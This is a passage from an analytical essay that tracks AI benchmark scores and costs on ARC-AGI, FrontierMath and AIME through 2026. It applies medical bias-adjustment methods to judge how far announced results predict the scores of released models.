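| Summer 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% ($0.51) | – |
| Summer 2025 | Grok 4 | about 68% (about $1) | about 16% ($2 to $4) |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 72.8% | 17.6% |
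| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% ($2.20) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | – | 45% ($77.16) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% ($11.64) | 54.2% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | 85.0% ($1.87) |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% ($0.02) | 61.4% ($0.04) |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

In the summer of 2025, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 scored eight to ten points below the cheaper o3-preview run, but they cost a dollar or less per puzzle, compared with $26 for that run. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* also lists the small GPT-5 Mini, which scored 54.3% at 12 cents per puzzle. Jeremy Berman's purpose-built system had cost about $29 per puzzle for nearly the same score as GPT-5 Mini.

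OpenAI's products passed 75.7% in December 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives launch figures of 86.2% for GPT-5.2 and 72.8% for GPT-5.1 a month earlier. The more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro also passed 87.5%, scoring 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* compares that price with roughly $4,500 a year earlier, which makes the new model about 390 times cheaper.

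Seven months later, a model from DeepSeek was much cheaper still. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that it scored 89.0% at two cents per puzzle, more than 200 times cheaper than the roughly $5 that ARC Prize had paid people. At its lowest reasoning effort, the model still scored 84.0%, well above the cheaper o3-preview run.

ARC-AGI-1 can no longer separate the leading models. Ten models on ARC Prize's list scored exactly 98.5%, the first of them Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. They may all be failing the same one or two puzzles.

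### What the falling price measures

The price fell steeply on any of ARC Prize's estimates for o3-preview, but the factor of 390 depends on which one is used. It would be about 290 with the first estimate of $3,400 per puzzle, and about 2,900 with the estimate based on o1-pro's price.

Most of the fall in cost per puzzle came from using fewer tokens. o3-preview generated about 57 million tokens per puzzle in its expensive run. GPT-5.2 costs $14 per million output tokens and GPT-5.2 Pro costs more, so Pro's $11.64 per puzzle buys at most about 830,000 tokens. Pro scored slightly higher than o3-preview with less than 1/68 as many tokens. The price per token fell at most sixfold, from the $80 per million that ARC Prize now assumes for o3-preview.

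Some of the tokens in an expensive run are unnecessary. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which is designed to reason for longer, used 138,000. Taking a fixed 1,024 samples per puzzle uses as many samples on easy puzzles as on hard ones.

Prices are also hard to compare because companies can change them without changing the model, as OpenAI did when it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, according to Generative AI's *Reasoning for a tenth of a cent*. The cost per puzzle also leaves out training. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde points out that a developer can spend any amount on training until the test puzzles look familiar to the model, and then answer them cheaply. The two-cent price a user pays per answer may be low partly because DeepSeek's training data included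 ARC-like puzzles, but nobody outside the company knows how much they helped.

### From 3% to 96% on ARC-AGI-2

The released o3 scored 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025, and the benchmark seemed to show the limit of what reasoning models could do. The best general model on ARC Prize's list of November 2026 scored 95.8%.

The first large gains were expensive. The start-up Poetiq built a system around Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly proposed a solution, checked it and corrected it. By ARC Prize's figures, this raised Gemini's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) notes that Poetiq beat the previous leader, Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 45% at $77.16.

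Poetiq's result also shows that a score on public puzzles may overstate how well a system does on semi-private ones. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that the company had claimed to beat the human average of 60% on the public set. When ARC Prize tested the system on the semi-private set, it scored 54%. Poetiq had found that many language models do much worse on semi-private ARC puzzles than on public ones.

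ARC Prize expected developers to build such loops into their own models eventually. Within weeks GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% by itself, nearly matching Poetiq's system. By the spring of 2026 an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% at $13.62 per puzzle. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reported 85.0% for GPT-5.5 at $1.87. DeepSeek V4 Flash then beat Poetiq's 2025 score at about one seven-hundredth of Poetiq's price.

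A new type of puzzle had therefore held back general models for little more than a year. The 2.9% score was a fair measure of o3, but it did not mark a lasting limit of reasoning models.

### FrontierMath and AIME

Customers waited about eight months for a model with the FrontierMath score of "over 25%" that OpenAI announced in December 2024. For comparison, the table shows Epoch AI's own measurements on the benchmark's first three tiers.

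| Released | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | about 10% |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 15% to 19% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25% (29% with ten times the token limit) |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | about 50% |

GPT-5 roughly matched OpenAI's December figure with Epoch's usual limit of 100,000 tokens per problem. OpenAI never published the cost of its run, so we can't calculate a price ratio like the one for ARC. But OpenAI probably used far more computation per problem to get its score. If so, customers could get about the same result with an ordinary set-up by August.

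Models improved later and faster on the hardest problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 Tier 4 problems (31%). In results OpenAI published in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on that tier and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83%. Part of the rise comes from Epoch's corrections to the problems in June 2026, which raised every model's score, but they can't account for most of it.

The released o3 came within half a problem of the December AIME score only four months later, in April 2025, although it used tools. By the end of that year, GPT-5.2 had scored 99% on the 2025 exams, which left little room to measure further improvement.

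### Solvers built for one kind of puzzle

Like general-purpose models, the entries in ARC Prize's competition improved. The competition runs on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Entries have no internet access, so they can't use a model hosted on a company's servers. The budget is $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

A team at NVIDIA submitted the winning entry of 2025. The team moved the difficult reasoning ahead of the test by generating artificial puzzles and training its system on them. During the test, the system trained a little more on each new puzzle's examples before answering. It scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set at 20 cents per puzzle.

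A year later the winning score was 91.25%. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system, Fields Model, was one of four that passed the 85% target, and that all the winning solutions are open source. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the score came from the hidden part of the test. The standard error on 120 puzzles is about 2.6 points, and choosing the best of thousands of entries may have added a few points to the score. Both effects are far too small to explain a rise of 67 points.

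This result is in some ways cleaner than o3-preview's. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the private set, unlike the semi-private one, as in theory free from leaks, and the budget was small and fixed in advance. But the score is little evidence of general ability, because the entrants built their systems to solve ARC tasks, and such a system could score just as well without being able to do anything else.

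Much smaller systems get surprisingly far:

- mvakde's network learned from scratch in 90 minutes on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Training and testing for ARC-AGI-1 cost 67 cents in total.
- CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and learns from nothing but the puzzle in front of it. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each.
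- AlexNot, which Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe, has no neural network at all. It searches for short programs that fit the examples, and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each.

mvakde's 44% is close to the 41% that the released o3 scored at low effort, though on an easier-to-study public set. o3 could also write software and answer questions about law. mvakde's network can only fill in grids, and it depends heavily on what its designer knew about them. When mvakde replaced the part that encodes each cell's position in the grid with a version for ordinary text, the score fell to 24%. Training on each puzzle separately, instead of on all of them together, lowered it to 20%.

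Generative AI makes a similar comparison. BDH-CQ, a puzzle solver with 150 million parameters, scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.0007 per puzzle. The general model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.2% at low effort and cost 11 times as much. From the scores alone, a reader would think the two systems were about equally capable.

Narrow solvers also affect how much a general model's score counts as evidence. In December 2024 the best purpose-built system scored 53.6% on the semi-private set, so o3-preview's 75.7% was more than ARC-specific engineering had achieved. By December 2026 such engineering alone could reach 91% on a harder test. If a developer can get that far by training for the puzzles, a high score is quite likely even without a general gain, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. GPT-6.2's 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore weaker evidence of a general advance than o3-preview's lower score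 on ARC-AGI-1 was in 2024.

General models with nearly the same scores on some tests may also differ widely on others. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and are two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but on the ARC-AGI-3 games, ARC Prize lists 72.4% for Sonnet and 2.6% for Inkling. Different harnesses could explain much or all of that gap, because changing the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score by about 36 to 80 points, depending on reasoning effort.

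### Which early judgements held

On the day of the announcement, François Chollet called o3-preview's result a step change and wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024). This was a good forecast. Within a year, several companies' models had made large gains on ARC-AGI-2, and ordinary products had matched o3-preview's December scores.

Released models later reached about the level of o3-preview's score at a lower price, which would be unexpected if that score had come only from heavy spending and training on ARC puzzles. This counts against dismissing the score just because o3-preview had trained on such puzzles. mvakde makes a stronger case for dismissal, arguing that language models learn to solve ARC puzzles and not to reason in general. Their evidence is that every model's score collapsed when ARC-AGI-2 appeared, and that models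 without reasoning training still score in single digits there. The later rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores doesn't refute this argument, since developers could have trained on the new type of puzzle too.

Toby Ord thought the score was real but far ahead of what anyone could afford. He was right about 2024, but costs then fell much faster than he expected. He had forecast a fourfold fall each year, at which rate a 390-fold reduction would have taken more than four years. It took one year, and by July 2026 costs had fallen more than 100,000-fold. His forecast was based on the price of computation, so it could not have allowed for models that needed so much less of it.

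ARC Prize made a similar mistake in December 2025. It thought that better engineering would be enough to reach the target accuracy on ARC-AGI-2, but that doing so cheaply still required new science. Only a year later, four teams met the target within the competition's budget, though they may have needed new ideas to do it.

In December 2024, buyers were right to doubt, because of the cost, that a product could score 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. That objection held for about a year, until GPT-5.2 Pro came out.

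We can't tell from later models' scores how able o3-preview was. Other developers were improving their models anyway, so released products would probably have reached 87.5% by the end of 2025 whether or not ARC training had inflated o3-preview's score. If later success is about equally likely in both cases, its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The later scores may be inflated in the same way, since ARC Prize believes models now overfit to both of its older puzzle sets.

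Some evidence suggests that similar ARC-AGI-1 scores came from different abilities. GPT-5.1 scored 72.8% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly less than the cheaper o3-preview run. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 17.6%, while ARC Prize's estimate for that o3-preview run was about 4%. GPT-5.1 may have been better at working out unfamiliar rules, or OpenAI may have trained it on more puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, which came out after o3-preview's December test.

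## A combined estimate for o3's results

We can't tell from later models how capable o3-preview was, but a reader could have made a rough estimate on the day of the announcement and corrected it four months later. Medical researchers do something similar when they have to advise on a treatment despite flaws in most of the studies.

### Bias adjustment in medicine

*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) reanalysed eight studies of an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. Without it, some of these women form antibodies that can harm a later baby. The studies were poor evidence for a British decision because five compared treated women with women from earlier years, only one was a randomised trial, and several used a different dose from the one planned for the UK. The official guidance had relied mainly on the two most relevant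 studies, but Turner and colleagues kept all eight and adjusted each for its faults.

They distinguish internal bias from external bias. Internal bias comes from flaws that stop a study from measuring what it set out to measure. External bias comes from a mismatch between what the study set out to measure and what the decision-maker needs to know. Nobody knows the exact size of a bias, so four assessors each gave a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. The middle of the range is the expected bias. Half its width is the uncertainty, which works like a standard deviation. If the bias adds a fixed amount to the result, then:

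adjusted estimate = measured result − expected bias

adjusted standard error = √(standard error² + bias uncertainty²)

Before any adjustment, the injection cut the odds of forming antibodies to 0.28 of their usual level, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.46. Adjusting for every bias changed the estimate to 0.25 and almost tripled its variance, giving an interval of 0.11 to 0.56.

### Why a larger test does not help

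Adding questions shrinks the first term under the square root but not the second, so the combined standard error can't fall below the uncertainty about the bias. If that uncertainty is 15 points, including it raises the standard error for a score of 75.7% on 100 puzzles from 4.3 points to 15.6. With 400 puzzles the combined error would be 15.2 points, and with 10,000 it would be 15.0.

Precise studies therefore lose the most precision when adjusted for bias. The largest of the eight medical studies was very precise, and its standard error almost doubled when Turner and colleagues adjusted only for biases that add a fixed amount. *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors* (Welton, Ades and colleagues, 2009) gives formulas for the most that can be learned from trials with a high risk of bias.

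o3-preview's results include a good example. The model scored 82.8% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, and the standard error of that score is only 1.9 points. It is still a worse guide to the model's ability than the 75.7%, because anyone could have studied those puzzles beforehand.

### Adjusting the 75.7%

The size of the bias depends on what the result is used to estimate. ARC Prize ran the December test itself, on unpublished puzzles, so the 75.7% needs hardly any adjustment as a measure of what o3-preview could do with six samples. It needs much more adjustment as an estimate of the score of a released model without ARC training. In Turner and colleagues' terms, nearly all of the bias is external.

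This estimate uses two assumed biases, neither of them measured: training on public ARC puzzles added 5 points, give or take 7, and a model cheap enough to sell would lose another 10, give or take 13. If the two are independent, they total 15 points, give or take 15, which means the true total is about twice as likely to lie between 0 and 30 points as outside that range. Subtracting 15 from 75.7 gives an adjusted estimate of about 61%, with a standard error of √(4.3² + 15²), or about 16 points.

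The released o3 scored 53% at medium effort in April 2025, which is well within the adjusted range of 45% to 76% but far below the range of 67% to 84% that accounts only for chance. In June, ARC Prize listed the same model at 60.8% at high effort, the setting that had mostly timed out in April. The close match with the combined estimate of 61% is luck, since almost any score from the mid-forties to the mid-seventies would have fitted the adjusted range.

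The next table shows the adjusted estimate under different assumptions. The last two columns give the distance, in standard errors, between that estimate and each later score, assuming the runs are independent.

| Assumed bias | Adjusted estimate | Distance from 53% | Distance from 60.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% ± 4 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 ± 5 points | 71% ± 7 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 15 ± 5 points | 61% ± 7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
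| 15 ± 15 points | 61% ± 16 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 25 ± 10 points | 51% ± 11 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Only the assumption of no bias predicts both scores poorly. This isn't a fair test of the method, because all the assumed biases were chosen after the later scores were known. For the same reason, Turner and colleagues advise assessors to judge external biases without seeing a study's results.

### How far the three hypotheses should have moved

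The three hypotheses about o3-preview were that some system can solve these tasks regardless of cost, that a released product can solve them, and that the ability carries over to unfamiliar tasks. For ARC-AGI-1, "solve" means scoring at least 75%. The starting beliefs and likelihood ratios here are assumptions too.

The **any-price** hypothesis is that some system could solve the puzzles if cost didn't matter. A reasonable starting belief is 50%, because a large combination of competition entries had already reached 81% on the fully private set. If the hypothesis were false, scores of 75.7% and 87.5% in ARC Prize's own test would have required a leak of unpublished puzzles or extreme luck. This estimate assumes the scores were 50 times as likely if the hypothesis was true as if it was false, which raises the probability from 50% to 98%. Even a sceptic who started at 10% should have ended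 at 85%. The April re-tests don't affect this estimate because they were of a different model.

o1, the best model OpenAI had described before, scored no more than 35%, so the calculation starts from an assumed 5% chance that the version of o3 OpenAI later sold would reach 75%. The adjusted estimate of 61%, give or take 16 points, raises that chance to about 18%. This increase corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4, which is weak evidence on Goodman and Greenland's scale. In April the high-effort run was still incomplete, so 75% was not quite ruled out. If the medium-effort score of 53% was ten times as likely for a model that couldn't reach 75% as for one that could, the chance falls to 2%. The June score lowers it to almost zero.

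**Unfamiliar tasks.** The assumed starting belief that the ability carries over to unfamiliar tasks is 20%. The assumed probability of the December scores is 0.5 if it does and 0.2 if it doesn't, because a model can also do well by learning the common kinds of ARC rule. The ratio of 2.5 raises the belief to 38%. This is the least certain of the three estimates. If the 0.2 should have been 0.4, the belief rises only to 24%, and if it should have been 0.1, the belief rises to 56%.

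In the April results, the released o3 beat o1 by 18 points without direct ARC training, which favours the hypothesis slightly, by an assumed ratio of 1.5. But it scored about 3% on the new puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and a score that low is assumed to be three times as likely if the ability didn't carry over as if it did. That ratio would be higher if ARC Prize hadn't designed some of those puzzles to be hard for reasoning models. Together the two results halve the odds and lower belief to 24%, close to where it began.

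| Hypothesis (ARC-AGI-1) | Assumed belief before | After 20 December 2024 | After the April re-tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some system can, at any price | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| The released o3 can | 5% | 18% | 2% |
| The ability carries over | 20% | 38% | 24% |

Part of the April news was already known in March, when ARC Prize estimated that o3-preview itself would score only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2 with six samples. A reader who had lowered their belief because of that estimate should have lowered it much less in April, since both figures provide nearly the same information.

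### The same exercise for FrontierMath

Subtracting a fixed number of points works badly for a low score. With a bias of 15 points, give or take 15, OpenAI's 25.2% on FrontierMath would become 10%, give or take 15, a range that includes scores below zero. Turner and colleagues instead treat some biases as proportional, such as the bias from a higher dose, which multiplies a drug's effect rather than adding a constant to it.

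This estimate assumes that a released model in an ordinary set-up would keep half of the 25.2%, with a two-in-three chance that the true share is between a third and three quarters. That gives a score of about 13%, with a range of 8% to 19%, and only about a one-in-twenty chance that customers would soon get 25%. A careful reader could have made this estimate in December, because OpenAI had also announced a score of 10% or less for o3-preview in a more modest setting. Epoch AI later measured about 10%, which ruled out the 25%.

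The claim that some system could score 25% at any price started with a lower probability than the equivalent claim for ARC, because earlier models had scored under 2%. If we assume a starting probability of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 25, the result raises it to 74%. In January, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, which made a false jump more plausible. If that cut the ratio to 10, the probability should have dropped to 53%, recalculated from the original 10%. Epoch's re-test in April hardly bears on this claim, since it didn't use OpenAI's expensive set-up.

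It is much harder to say what the score implied about general mathematical ability. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* considers the possibility that the next model scores 60%. That model might have improved from an eighth-grader's level to a ninth-grader's at writing proofs, or it might have reached a researcher's level. The author could not tell which, and if the score is about equally likely in both cases, it doesn't help distinguish them.

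### Counting one cause twice

Possible faults in a benchmark result can overlap, so subtracting something for each can count the same cause more than once. ARC Prize listed four differences in the released o3: it was a different model, used less computation, was tuned for products and had no direct ARC training. The first three largely describe one decision, to turn an expensive research system into something OpenAI could sell.

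The assumed bias of 15 points included 10 for this change. Someone who subtracts 10 for the smaller model and another 10 for the reduced computation counts it twice, which gives a total bias of 25 points and an estimate of 51%. That is closer to the 53% measured at medium effort, but only by coincidence. OpenAI's two December FrontierMath scores for o3-preview suggest that its settings alone were worth about 15 points. Making the same mistake there, by subtracting 15 for the settings and another 15 for the change of model, would give the released o3 an impossible score of about −5%.

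The reader can check for double-counting by asking whether a discount would still be needed if the other cause were absent. If OpenAI had sold o3-preview unchanged but with less computation, some discount for computation would still be needed. But if the new model uses less computation because it is smaller, one discount should cover both differences.

Distinct biases can also be related. Turner and colleagues treated the injection's dose and timing as independent, and later thought they should have combined them. When two biases tend to be large together, treating them as independent makes the result look too certain. If the two assumed ARC biases always rose and fell together, their combined uncertainty would be 7 + 13 = 20 points instead of 15.

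### Keeping a discount after the re-test

The 53% came from a released model that OpenAI had not trained directly on ARC puzzles. It would be a mistake to lower this score to 38% by subtracting 15 points for ARC training and heavy spending, because those problems affected only the earlier score.

The right step is to combine the two estimates, weighting each in proportion to one divided by its variance. The December estimate is 61%, give or take 16, and the April measurement is 53%, give or take 5. December gets about 9% of the weight, so the combined estimate is 54%, close to the April figure. If the reader had subtracted 15 points from the December score but ignored the uncertainty in that adjustment, December would have received more than half of the weight.

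However, the estimate must still include discounts for faults that the re-test shared with the original test. ARC Prize used the same 100 puzzles both times, so a leak of those puzzles would have affected both scores. The released model had probably also seen public ARC material, which weakens the claim about unfamiliar tasks. The errors that Epoch AI later corrected in FrontierMath had probably lowered both o3 scores.

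### The objection that the inputs are guesses

A critic can fairly say that these calculations make guesses look precise. Nobody measured the 15 points, and a different guess would give a different answer. Evidence from medicine partly supports this criticism. For *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*, researchers took the trials that a statistical model rated most and least biased in each of a set of reviews, then asked for an opinion on which of the two was more biased. The opinions agreed only moderately with the model, even though the pairs were extreme.

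Turner and colleagues reply that the usual alternative, leaving out the weaker studies and treating the rest as perfect, involves even stronger judgements, which go unstated. Similarly, anyone who took the 75.7% as a forecast for the released o3 assumed no bias, and anyone who dismissed it as a stunt assumed that nearly all of it was bias. Stating a figure, such as 15, lets critics dispute it. The stated guesses may also matter less than feared. When Turner and colleagues repeated the whole medical analysis with each assessor's figures alone, the four answers ran from 0.25 to 0.31, all strongly in favour of the injection.

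A reader who is unwilling to choose even a rough figure for the bias can use a range instead. Raices Cruz, Troffaes and colleagues (2022), in *A robust Bayesian bias‐adjusted random effects model for consideration of uncertainty*, developed a method for cases where people can't agree on one distribution for the bias. A simple version for o3 lets the expected bias range from 5 to 25 points and keeps the uncertainty at 15 points. The adjusted estimate then lies between 51% and 71%, and the chance that a released o3 would score at least 75% lies between 6% and 39%. Even at the upper end of that range, a buyer in December 2024 should have expected a released o3 to score below 75%.

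Data can also replace some of the guesses. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* cites a study of 228 medical meta-analyses in which poor randomisation and a lack of blinding were each associated with effects about 10% too large on average. Benchmark researchers could build a similar record from pairs of announced and re-tested scores. The gaps so far range from an average of 0.7 points for eight developers on GPQA Diamond to 21 points for o3-mini on FrontierMath. With so wide a range, the overall average would be a poor guide to the next announcement, but a tester could sort the pairs by how unusual the developer's settings were and use the closest matches.
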